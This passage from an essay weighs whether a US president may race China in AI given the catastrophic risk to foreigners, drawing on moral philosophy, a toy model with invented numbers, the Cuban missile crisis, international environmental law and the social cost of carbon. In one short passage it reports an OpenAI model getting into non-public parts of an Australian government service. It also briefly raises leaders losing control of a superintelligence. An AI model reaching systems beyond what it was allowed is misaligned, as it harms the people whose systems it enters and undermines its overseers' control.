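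A ceiling on the total risk is also a problem, because it can leave a leader with no permitted strategy. In the simple model of the race, which uses invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe was 15% if America and China both raced, 10% if America held back alone and 2% under a verified pact. A president with a ceiling of 5% could sign the pact, but if China refused, both of his remaining options would exceed the ceiling. It makes more sense to limit how much risk he adds compared with the safest strategy open to him. Without a pact, racing would add five percentage points, which he would have to defend to the woman in Nairobi.

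### Helping foreigners and not harming them

An obligation to prevent harm to anyone, anywhere, would be very demanding. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them in Africa, yet few of us think a US president must keep spending on it until the next dollar would do more good at home. He may put American hospitals first, but it doesn't follow that he may cause harm abroad, for example by dumping those hospitals' waste in Kenya.

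The philosopher Thomas Pogge built an account of patriotism on this difference. In *The bounds of nationalism*, Pogge (1996) argued that the priority governments may give their own citizens over foreigners is limited in scope. He later described a ranking of duties that he took to be common sense. The duty not to harm others unduly comes first, and we owe it equally to everyone. Duties to help and protect come below it, and they are strongest towards our families, weaker towards compatriots and weakest towards unrelated foreigners. For example, a father may buy shoes for his own son even when a stranger's son needs them more, but he may not take the other boy's shoes.

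Many nationalists could accept limits on the risks a leader imposes on people in other countries. Jeff McMahan's *The Limits of National Partiality* defines nationalism as the view that members of a nation may, and often must, give each other some priority. Someone can hold that view without believing that a nation may endanger outsiders.

Pogge's own use of the ranking was controversial. He argued that rich countries harm the world's poor by enforcing unfair economic rules, rather than merely failing to help them. Carnegie Council (2005) notes that this argument makes reform much more urgent than an appeal to generosity would. Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, objected that even if states do this harm, it doesn't follow that their individual citizens do. This objection does little to excuse a president, because he directs what the state does.

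Pogge's argument was about poverty, but it is in some ways easier to apply to AI. Economists can argue for decades about whether a trade rule makes Kenyans poorer, but if an American AI system killed people in Kenya, few people would doubt that Americans had harmed them. A president might still say that he only failed to stop a private company, and that failing to prevent harm is less serious than causing it. That would be a fair defence for a president who had left the companies alone. But a president who races by paying for data centres, buying the companies' products for the armed forces and blocking limits on their work has helped create the danger.

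In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel treated the duty not to harm people as agent-relative. If I could prevent two murders by committing one, the agent-neutral reason to reduce the number of murders would favour committing it, but most of us think I may not. So the woman in Nairobi has two claims against an American president. He has a reason to prevent her death, as everyone does, and a special reason not to cause it himself. Some defences of racing answer only one of these claims.

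### When the harm is only a risk

Pogge's ranking is easiest to apply when the harm is certain, but racing might harm nobody. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of harm still violates the rights of the person exposed to it. If any chance at all did, nobody would be allowed to drive through a town. A threshold such as one in a million would need a justification, since traditional theories of rights don't excuse a thief who steals only a penny. Hansson knows of no theory of rights that solves this problem.

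We often don't need to know exactly where the line is, because some risks are far from it. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a level of lethal risk too low to worry about are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He cautions that the fact that people accept these risks doesn't make them acceptable. The five percentage points in the model are a risk of 1 in 20, which is 500 times the highest of these figures. Even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, it would be 1 in 2,000, still five times that figure.

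An example from Hansson suggests that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if the harm never happens. An engineer must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport crosses it. Without the work, there is a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. She does nothing and the bridge holds. If only the outcome mattered, she would have acted rightly towards the driver, but few people would say that she did.

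A president who thinks the warnings are false may feel that he is not imposing any risk. Hansson describes someone who opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is empty. If another person then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can refuse without contradicting himself, because we need more certainty when more is at stake. Trump may be confident that the danger of AI is a hoax, and that may be enough for him to say so in an interview, but he needs more certainty to act on that belief when other people's lives are at stake.

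### What would make the risk acceptable to the people who bear it?

If the woman in Nairobi agreed to run the risk, she would have much less to complain about. Requiring everyone's actual consent is usually hopeless, as Hansson explains, because you could forbid me to drive in your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, leaving us in "a society of stalemates". This objection is weaker for frontier AI, because only a few companies in two countries build the most advanced systems. Those countries' governments could ask other governments what they would accept without disrupting everyone else's lives. Requiring every government to agree would still be a mistake, since any dictator could refuse until the others met his demands.

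Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson objects that people differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so a cautious person and a bold one might never agree on a rule, however fair the conditions.

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be outweighed if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly fits, because drivers endanger each other a little and all of them get to work. Kenyans, by contrast, don't expose Americans to any danger comparable to that of frontier AI, and they have no share in deciding how fast it develops.

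Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting the people affected by a policy into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide, and looking for troubling combinations. The same person can be in more than one group. If the United States races, its president is in all three. An American voter is exposed, may benefit and has a small say. The woman in Nairobi is exposed and may benefit a little, but she has no say. An American shareholder in an AI company is exposed too, but he has bought shares that could make him rich.

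The United States and China each endanger the other by racing, but this exchange of risks is fair only if it also works to the advantage of the people exposed. Two neighbours who store dynamite in their cellars, each because the other does, are equally reckless. Both would be better off if they stopped, and the families across the street, who are also in danger, get nothing from the arrangement.

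Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, asks whether we can justify a policy to each person, given the chances it gives that person beforehand. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first would certainly save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but Frick thinks we may use it, because it is the better prospect for every child and nobody knows in advance who will die.

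Racing would be like the second vaccine if it improved everyone's prospects. It might improve the prospects of an American who fears Chinese domination, but a Kenyan who expects to live much the same life whoever wins would face the extra danger and get no benefit. Frick's approach would then compare the strongest individual claim on each side, regardless of how many people share each claim.

### "China would do it anyway"

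Some people who build AI already use this defence. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence because he believed it would happen without him. The paper describes developers who fear catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each does what makes sense alone and everyone ends up worse off. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes governments in the same way, saying that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first.

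If China would cause the same catastrophe anyway, the agent-neutral reason for the United States to hold back is weaker. It disappears only if American restraint would make no difference, since reducing the risk of everyone dying by even one percentage point would prevent about 83 million expected deaths.

The special reason not to cause the harm applies to the risk from a country's own systems, which racing can raise by more than it raises the total. Suppose that when both countries race, American systems account for 9 of the 15 percentage points of risk and Chinese systems for 6. If America held back alone, the total might fall to 10 points, with 9 from Chinese systems and 1 from American ones, because China would more often develop advanced AI first. Racing would then raise the total risk by five points and the risk from American systems by eight. A president who says that China would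 have imposed much of the risk anyway would be right about the total, but would still have to justify the eight-point increase from American systems.

The defence would also excuse too much. If two factories upstream of a village each release enough poison to kill everyone there, each owner can truthfully say that the villagers would have died anyway. If this cleared one owner, it would clear the other, and nobody would have wronged the villagers. Chinese officials could use the same defence as easily as American ones. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues recall, a commission that advises Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably conclude that the danger was coming whatever China did.

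It is also a better defence for Musk than for a president, who has much more influence over whether the thing would happen anyway.

### Danger as a side effect of self-defence

A supporter of racing could say that the president is defending his people and does not want to hurt anyone. Many moral philosophers think it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause that harm intentionally. For example, a pilot who destroys an enemy arms factory may know that the blast will kill a family next door, but their deaths don't help him, and he would be glad if they escaped. In this respect racing is less bad than the British raids on German cities, where civilian deaths were part of the plan.

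But the same philosophers say that harm done as a side effect must be in proportion to the defender's aim. A man attacked in a crowded street may shoot his attacker, even at some risk to passers-by, but he may not blow up the street. Five extra percentage points of risk would mean roughly 400 million expected deaths, almost all of them in other countries. Protecting a country from conquest might justify a great deal of harm, but it's hard to see how it could justify that much, especially if a less dangerous form of protection was available.

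Self-defence also normally requires an attacker, and China has not attacked the United States with AI. A leader who claims self-defence faces much the same difficulties as one who claims a supreme emergency, but must also persuade the bystanders.

Supporters of racing seldom mention that Kenyans and Brazilians might have a right to defend themselves against America if its race put them in serious danger without their consent. They have little power to do so, but China and Russia have more, and Hendrycks and his colleagues expect rival governments to sabotage any project that threatened to dominate them. A president who justifies racing as self-defence should consider whether he would accept the same justification from someone who bombed an American data centre.

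### Foreigners may gain too

Racing might still be fair if the people it endangers also stood to gain from it, and the possible gains are large. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Rendall and colleagues add that growth might ease tensions between countries, and that advanced AI might help governments monitor arms control agreements. A Kenyan with an incurable disease could have as much to hope for from AI as an American with the same disease.

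Hansson's example of a polluting factory in Sweden shows why this isn't enough. The factory's economic benefits to Swedes as a whole outweigh its total harm to health, but the people who live next to it bear the whole health risk and receive only a small share of the benefits. They can't tell from the Swedish total whether they should put up with that risk. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* requires a benefit to the individual who runs the risk, so the woman in Nairobi would need more than a forecast that humanity will be richer.

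Most of the benefits also come from having advanced AI at all, and racing only brings them sooner. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, getting it a year earlier would save 30 million people. Racing would then have to bring it forward by more than 13 years, a very long time in AI, to make up for 400 million expected deaths. The case for racing would be a little stronger if the safety work that slower progress allowed turned out to be useless, and if rivalry brought cures that cooperation never would.

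A president who sincerely believed that foreigners would gain could make the gain more certain by signing a treaty that promised poorer countries access to new medicines and the most useful AI systems. He could do this before the risk peaked, since compensation afterwards would not help people who had died.

### Counting foreigners in the model

How much all this changes a president's calculation depends on the number of foreigners, about 23 for every American, and on the weight w that the president gives to one foreigner's interests compared with one American's. If w is 1, they count equally, and if w is 0.05, one American counts as much as twenty foreigners.

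Suppose that foreigners don't care who wins the race but lose C if there is a catastrophe. Counting only Americans, with W at 1, racing was better than holding back alone if C was below 4.8. Racing exposes foreigners to the same five extra points of risk and gives them nothing in return, so the condition becomes:

C(1 + 23w) < 4.8

| Weight of one foreigner (w) | Racing is better than holding back alone only if C is below |
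|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 |

If C is 1, catastrophe is worse than a Chinese victory by the same amount that a Chinese victory is worse than an American one. A leader who believes this should race only if he thinks one American counts for more than about six foreigners. If foreigners count equally, racing makes sense only if a worldwide catastrophe would be barely worse than coming second.

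These results are quite fragile because the formula rests on several unstated assumptions. One is that foreigners score 0 whoever wins, the same score Americans get when China wins. That is pessimistic about life in countries such as Kenya or France. If foreigners instead score 1 whoever wins, they have more to lose from a catastrophe. The threshold then falls from 2.2 to 1.7 when w is 0.05, and racing is never better when w is 1.

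Some foreigners also care who wins. About four of the 23 are Chinese, and they may fear an American victory as much as Americans fear a Chinese one. Counting that fear lowers the threshold by about the same amount. But many people in Taiwan, Japan or Europe might feel much as Americans do about Chinese domination. If a quarter of all foreigners had the same stake as Americans and the rest were indifferent, the threshold at w = 1 would rise from 0.2 to 1.35. If all foreigners had that stake, it would return to 4.8 whatever weight they were given. A supporter of racing therefore has good reason to ask foreigners what they want.

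The formula gives foreigners the same weight, w, whether a president is helping or endangering them. Pogge would let him give them a low weight when deciding whom to help, but full weight when deciding whom to endanger. Racing endangers them, so on his view w should be 1. Frick would compare one American's expected gain from racing with one Kenyan's expected loss, rather than adding up everyone's interests. On these numbers, the American's claim is stronger if C is below 2.4. This test is more favourable to racing than adding up everyone's interests equally, because it ignores how many foreigners there are.

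All these thresholds compare racing with holding back unilaterally. If China would keep a pact, racing is better for Americans only if C is below about 0.15. Giving each foreigner even a twentieth of the weight of an American lowers that threshold to 0.07.

### Kennedy in October 1962

At least one president has knowingly accepted a serious risk to the world. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile bases under construction in Cuba. The missiles could reach most of the continental United States and much of Latin America, according to the *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "between one out of three and even". Harvard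 Gazette (2007) attributes the same odds to historians, along with an estimate of 100 million deaths had war broken out.

Those figures imply between 33 and 50 million expected deaths. Many of the dead would have been people whose governments had no part in the dispute. In *One Step from Nuclear War*, Sherwin (2012) imagines that the war happened and killed more than 200 million North Americans and at least twice as many people in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. In his scenario, there are no reliable figures for deaths among Western Europeans, Africans, Asians or Australians.

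People still disagree about whether Kennedy was right. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked for him, thought the crisis had shown the world that the United States was determined and responsible in using its power. Sorensen was still proud of the outcome 45 years later, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Recalling the Cuban missile crisis* (2018). Richard Walton, a critic of Kennedy's foreign policy, argued in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that going to the brink of war was irresponsible and that the administration knew it was unnecessary.

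Walton's charge has some support from inside the White House. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said at the first meeting that the missiles made little difference to the military balance, since the Soviet Union could already hit American cities from its own territory. Kennedy also had to consider how weak he would look to voters and other governments if he let them stay. If McNamara was right, Kennedy risked a nuclear war partly to protect his country's reputation. He might have answered that a reputation for weakness would have led to a worse crisis later, perhaps over Berlin. But self-defence is a much better reason than prestige to endanger bystanders, and that is also true for a president who wants to stay ahead in AI.

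Kennedy's defenders can point out that most of his advisers urged him to bomb the missile sites and then invade, and that he chose a less dangerous course. The Harvard Gazette reports that the Soviets, as Americans learned decades later, had nine tactical nuclear missiles in Cuba for use against an invasion, and that their commanders had permission to fire them without further orders. Historians have since questioned whether the commanders had that permission, but Kennedy didn't know the missiles were there, so he was lucky as well as careful.

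The comparison with AI is least comforting on whether leaders could still stop once they wanted to. Michael Dobbs, who wrote a history of the crisis, told an interviewer that by the end Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, "were pretty much on the same side", according to Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008). Both wanted to get out, and both could still call off their forces. Leaders who lost control of a superintelligence could not call it off, however much they agreed. Kennedy got out partly by promising not to invade Cuba and privately agreeing to remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey, a concession his administration kept secret for years.

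## What do law and government practice say about harm to foreigners?

Governments have accepted some duties to people in other countries, mostly in disputes about smoke, rivers and greenhouse gases. Legal scholars have tried to explain these duties with theories of what a government is for, and American officials have had to decide what dollar value to assign to harm abroad. Very little of this work concerns AI, so anyone using it to judge an AI race usually has to extend it.

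### Governments as trustees for everyone

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, the Israeli legal scholar Benvenisti (2013) wrote that people used to think of a country as a large estate, separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. He thought a flat in a crowded tower block was now a better comparison. The flat's owner can paint the walls any colour, but she has to think about the people upstairs before she knocks down a wall.

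In a summary of the article, Benvenisti (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, gives three reasons why a government holds its power partly on behalf of outsiders:

- Peoples have a right to self-determination so that they can control their own lives. They lose some of that control when a foreign government makes decisions that affect them and they have no say.
- All individuals have equal moral worth, so a government that treats foreigners differently has to justify it.
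- The earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes the others an explanation.

Benvenisti lets governments put their own citizens first, but he asks them at least to consider foreigners' interests, give the people affected a voice, and accommodate those interests when governments lose nothing by doing so. In catastrophes, governments may have to accommodate them even at some loss. These duties apply even if other states do not do the same.

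A president who accepted the duties to consider foreigners' interests and listen to them would ask how racing affected Kenyans, for example, and hear their objections before deciding. He could still choose to race. The duty to make sacrifices in a catastrophe would constrain him much more, but Benvenisti's summary doesn't specify how large those sacrifices must be. Even the duty to listen goes further than current practice, since other countries have no say in the warning channel between Washington and Beijing.

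The legal philosopher McCrudden (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, sympathised with the conclusion but not the argument. He wanted to know why people have equal worth, because the answer affects what we owe them. He also saw no historical evidence that humanity had ever entrusted territory to states. He thought the duties covered far too much, since they apply to any decision that may harm anyone abroad, and bind Haiti towards the United States as well as the United States towards Haiti. He suggested relying on self-interest, promises or membership of a shared community instead. His objection about scope is weak against a duty to avoid a worldwide catastrophe, because even a much narrower theory would probably include that duty.

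The word "trustee" also has an ugly history. When European powers met in Berlin in 1885 to settle how to divide Africa, they professed concern for the well-being of its inhabitants. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, keeps the word partly because this history reminds people that trustees need watching. In his view, trustees must prove they are serving the people they claim to serve. A president who said he was racing to save humanity from Chinese AI would therefore have to show that humanity was better off for it.

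### Can a government serve two sets of people?

The law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent offered a different theory in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) and restated it in *The Internal Morality of International Law* (2018). They argue that international law authorises a state to hold public power on condition that it uses that power on behalf of everyone subject to it. A policy passes their test if we could understand it as something the state does on behalf of the people it affects. A rule that makes tobacco companies print health warnings passes, although it limits their freedom of expression. Torture fails, because nobody could torture a prisoner on the prisoner's behalf.

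Fox-Decent and Criddle's best example of a duty to outsiders is the refugee. International law divides the earth's surface among states, and if every state could turn her away, she would be trespassing wherever she stood. They conclude that states can claim their territory on humanity's behalf only if they also protect people who have nowhere to go. Goodin reached a similar conclusion by treating states as a way of dividing up everyone's duties.

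The theory rests on two principles. The first forbids using people merely as means, and the second forbids domination, which occurs when one person is subject to another's arbitrary will, even if the more powerful person never abuses the power. The second principle counts against the decisive lead in AI that Aschenbrenner hoped for. If the United States or China won a lead that let it overpower every other country at will, it would dominate them all, however kindly it behaved.

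It is less clear that Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory covers accidents. A prisoner or an asylum seeker is plainly subject to a state's power, but the American government claims no authority over a woman in Nairobi when it lets a company train a dangerous model. She might answer that being killed by the model would affect her more than most laws do. Criddle and Fox-Decent would need an argument like that for their theory to cover her.

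Mégret (2018), in *Preface*, doubts that a government can be a fiduciary for both its own people and the rest of the world. In private law, a fiduciary typically puts one person ahead of everyone else, and nobody can be exclusively loyal to both a nation and the world. Saying that a government owes foreigners "due regard" doesn't settle how much regard it owes them, or whose interests prevail in a conflict. Fox-Decent and Criddle reply that states already balance such duties when they fight wars, detain foreigners and admit refugees. They think a state that attacks an armed group abroad should have to show it used the least harmful means available, although other critics say the law doesn't go that far.

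Mégret's objection is strongest when a government is distributing benefits. It is much weaker against the duty not to harm, which Pogge thought we owe equally to everyone. If a trustee dumps the trust's rubbish in a family's garden, the family can complain even if they aren't beneficiaries of the trust.

Leib and Galoob objected in *Fiduciary Political Theory* that fiduciary duties govern how people deliberate, while international law governs only how states behave. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) replied in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* that private law often disregards motives too. For example, a trustee who buys from the trust without permission breaks the rules even if she acts in good faith. This answers the legal objection well. The rule against harming other countries is older than this debate and doesn't depend on which side is right about the word "fiduciary".

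### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail in British Columbia released sulphur dioxide that drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal decided that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. Although a private company owned the smelter, the tribunal held Canada responsible for the damage. It awarded compensation and set rules for how the smelter could operate.

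*Trail Smelter* offers Kenyans only limited help. Canada and the United States had agreed to the arbitration, the farmers had already lost crops, and the tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, which nobody can provide for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Later decisions widened the rule. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It said a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court confirmed that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other countries.

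The same judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. A government that regards the AI race as a fight for survival would find some comfort in that, but the judges did not say that such use was lawful. The government would also have to show that it was defending itself against something.

The International Court of Justice delivered its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* on 23 July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, it was the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history. The judges found duties in both treaties and customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding. A country that leaves the climate treaties therefore still has a duty to prevent significant harm. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*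 explains that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, so a country can object to a breach even if others suffer most of the damage.

The opinion is not binding, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes that it has considerable legal and political weight. The judges used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing fairness between generations. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, sees this as support for his theory. It does support the theory, but a phrase about future generations doesn't commit the court to everything he thinks governments owe foreigners alive now.

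### What due diligence demands

The duty to prevent harm is a duty of due diligence, which means a government must make a serious effort to prevent it. A government can meet this duty even if harm occurs, and can breach it even if none does. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river on the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the environmental risks, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm.

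Under the court's decisions, diligence requires a government to assess a risky project beforehand, keep up with the science, and notify and consult the countries in danger. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill in Uruguay, the judges added that a government must not only have suitable rules but also enforce them and supervise private companies. The standard is stricter for greater dangers and for countries with more money and expertise.

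In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who advise the UN, drafted articles on preventing harm across borders. The articles define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. That definition suits AI well, but the articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm that an activity does through its "physical consequences". They might therefore cover an AI system that helped someone release a virus, but might not cover one that shut down a foreign country's banks.

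If the rule does cover frontier AI, American practice in 2026 looks weak. An executive order lets companies choose whether the government reviews their new models, which is hard to call supervision. The government can't easily claim that it lacks the power to do more, since it blocked two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks. American officials also now have more reason to know that harm can cross borders, because an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service. That knowledge matters because Albania's liability depended on what it knew.

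But no court has applied the rule to AI, and governments disagree about whether a similar duty binds them in cyberspace. The International Court of Justice probably couldn't hear a case against either the United States or the People's Republic of China. The United States stopped accepting the court's general jurisdiction in the 1980s and China has never accepted it, so each would have to consent to a lawsuit in some other way. Compensation also requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the injury, according to CMS's *ICJ issues Landmark Advisory Opinion on State Obligations regarding Climate Change*. That link might be hard to prove after a small disaster, and compensation would be impossible after one that killed everyone.

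In the climate opinion, the judges accepted that many states together cause the harm and that each can still be responsible for its own failure to act. By that reasoning, an American president would have to answer for how he supervised American companies, whatever China did or would have done.

### Does international law already require states to regulate AI?

Law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They point out that existing laws deal with narrower problems such as privacy and consumer safety. The European Union's AI Act requires ways to switch some systems off, but it doesn't directly address extinction. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

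Their argument has four main steps:

1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but most accept that the risk is above zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. It holds that governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay could have irreversible results.
3. The principle has expanded beyond the environment and now covers any threat to humanity's existence.
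4. The human right to life requires states to act against threats to life, so they must regulate AI.

The first step is reasonable but doesn't establish much, because many risks are above zero. The argument works only if the risk is large enough to take seriously, and the surveys of researchers are better evidence of that than the word "non-zero".

Lawyers are divided on the second step. Druzin and colleagues themselves say that the exact legal contours of the precautionary principle remain debated. Many environmental treaties contain some version of it, and in 2011 a chamber of the international tribunal for the law of the sea saw a trend towards making it customary law. The 2025 climate opinion adds support, because the judges treated precaution as part of due diligence. It is fairly safe to say that a government can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring a serious environmental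 threat. Lawyers disagree about whether precaution is a separate rule that binds every state on every subject.

The third step goes furthest beyond settled law. The best-known statement of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, addresses "environmental degradation". Druzin and his colleagues can fairly argue that it would be odd to protect the environment from uncertain dangers but not people. That is a good reason for states to extend the principle. But states make customary law by following a rule and accepting it as binding, and few have yet done so for AI.

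The right to life supports the fourth step more firmly, at least within a country. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived nearby. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier, and the European Court of Human Rights later held that Turkey had violated the victims' right to life by failing to act. An American could make a similar complaint if her government ignored its own experts' warnings about AI. She would still have to show that the danger was real and fairly close, which would be harder than it was for methane because superintelligence doesn't exist.

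The woman in Nairobi would have more trouble. In 2020, six young people from Portugal asked the European Court of Human Rights to hold 32 other countries responsible for the effects of their emissions. The court refused in 2024 because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. The UN committee that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights has a broader view of states' duties. It thinks they extend to people abroad whose right to life is affected by a state's activities in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. But the United States denies that the treaty applies outside its territory, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Human rights law therefore gives her less protection from these two governments than from others, even though they are the most able to endanger her.

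Even if all four steps succeeded, they would establish only a duty to regulate, which a government might meet without pausing by requiring tests, inspections and a reliable way to shut systems down. Supporters of racing could also invoke precaution against permanent Chinese domination, which would be uncertain and irreversible too. The principle is much more useful against a president who refuses to regulate because nobody has proved the danger. Trump's remark that the warnings are a hoax is roughly that kind of refusal.

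### What is a ton of carbon worth?

When American officials write a rule that affects greenhouse gas emissions, they can estimate the "social cost of carbon", which is the harm in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Since the gas spreads around the world, they have to decide whether to count harm to foreigners, and presidents have disagreed about whether they should.

| Decision | Whose harm it counted | Main estimate for a ton emitted in 2020 |
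|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | Everyone's | About $50 |
| Trump, from 2017 | Americans' | About $7, or $1 with a higher discount rate |
| Biden, 2021 | Everyone's | $51 |
| Biden's Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | Everyone's | $190 |
| Trump, from 2025 | Generally nobody's | None |

A discount rate reduces the value of future harm, so a higher rate gives a lower estimate. The estimate fell from $50 to $7 because it left out harm to foreigners, and later rose to $190 because of newer research and a lower discount rate.

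Peter Howard and Jason Schwartz defended the global figure in 2017 with an argument from reciprocity. Suppose a ton of emissions does $50 of harm, $7 of it to Americans, and costs $40 to avoid. If the United States counts only the harm to Americans, it won't spend the $40. Other countries that reason the same way won't cut their emissions either, and Americans will suffer from all of them. But if American action leads other countries to avoid five more tons, the six tons together save Americans $42, which is more than the $40 spent. On this argument, a president can count harm to foreigners purely for the sake of his own citizens.

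Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi argued in 2016 for the domestic figure. Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and Congress normally passes laws for Americans. The Clean Air Act, for example, aims to protect "the Nation's air resources" and the health and welfare of its population. Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 instructions for analysing regulations, tells officials to focus on citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Gayer and Viscusi didn't object to showing both figures but thought relying on the global one alone would hide from Americans how much of the benefit went to people abroad.

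The statutory argument is respectable but not conclusive. The Clean Air Act's section on pollution that endangers people in other countries applies only if the other country gives the United States essentially the same rights. In 2016 a federal appeals court let the Energy Department count worldwide benefits under a law about national energy conservation. In 2020 a federal judge in California rejected a rule that relied on a domestic-only estimate of the harm from methane. Neither decision requires every agency to use a global estimate.

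On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump disbanded the group that had produced the government's joint estimates. In his order, he objected, among other things, that the figure had no basis in legislation. In May the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that these gases endanger Americans' health and welfare, which had been the basis for its limits on emissions from cars. None of these steps follows from the argument for counting only harm to Americans, because that harm was still valued at $7.

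### Would reciprocity work for AI?

An American agency writing a safety rule for AI would have to decide how to count harm to foreigners. In 2023 the Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the federal guidance on regulatory analysis, to give agencies more room to count effects abroad, including when doing so might encourage other countries to reciprocate. Trump reinstated the 2003 version in 2025. An agency that follows it would focus on American lives and report deaths abroad separately.

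Under the reciprocity argument, ignoring harm to foreigners could be a mistake even for a president who cares only about Americans. He wants China's officials to consider 340 million Americans when they decide how thoroughly to test a new model, and they have less reason to do so if he ignores 1.4 billion Chinese. If each government counted both populations, each would give more weight to a worldwide catastrophe, and people in both countries would be safer. Such a bargain also needs only two governments at first, while a climate agreement needs dozens to cooperate.

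But reciprocity gives a government a reason to consider only people whose own government can do something in return. Kenya, for example, has no frontier AI company to restrain. Americans and Chinese together make up about a fifth of humanity, and a bargain between their governments could ignore the other four-fifths. Those people would still benefit from any precautions that prevented a worldwide catastrophe, but they would have less protection from dangers that fell mainly on them, such as an AI system that the two powers tested or used only outside their own countries.

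Carbon emissions also cause harm gradually. Each ton that America doesn't emit reduces the damage a little, even if China emits more, and if China breaks a promise, America can respond the next year. But one careless AI project might cause the whole catastrophe, and a country that cheated might gain an irreversible lead. Reciprocity usually depends on being able to respond to bad behaviour afterwards, which might not be possible with AI.

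The risk from AI is also harder to measure than the harm from emissions. Governments can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, and economists can argue about whether a ton does $50 or $190 of harm, but nobody can say how much a particular training run adds to the chance of extinction. So China could claim to count American lives while assuming that its models were perfectly safe. For AI, exchanging precautions that each side can check, such as tests and inspections, would make more sense than exchanging promises about how to value lives.

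Counting harm to foreigners might also change an American decision about AI less than one about carbon. About 86% of the harm from a ton of carbon falls on foreigners, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill every American too. By Shulman and Thornley's argument, an official who counted only Americans could still justify very expensive precautions if he counted the risk at all.

The history of the carbon figure gives China a reason to be cautious about any American promise. The US government changed whose harm it counted in 2017, 2021 and 2025, each time soon after a new president took office. Chinese officials who agreed to slow down because it had started to count Chinese lives would have to wonder what the next president would do. An agreement would need something harder to reverse than instructions from the budget office.

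## May a leader give up national advantage to make the world safer?

A president who slowed American AI for the sake of the world would be giving up a lead that isn't his. Taxpayers, investors and engineers produced it, and many citizens want to keep it. Whether he may give some of it away depends partly on how much they would lose.

Sometimes a country would lose nothing overall by giving up some advantage. In the worked model, the pact with China barely changed America's chance of winning and made catastrophe much less likely, so nearly every American would be better off with it.

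Other limits would leave citizens slightly worse off. Suppose an American company builds a model that can break into most computer systems. American banks and hospitals can repair their systems within a month, but those in Kenya need four. If the government delays the model's release for the extra three months, American companies lose some sales, China slightly narrows the American lead, and most of the benefit goes to people abroad.

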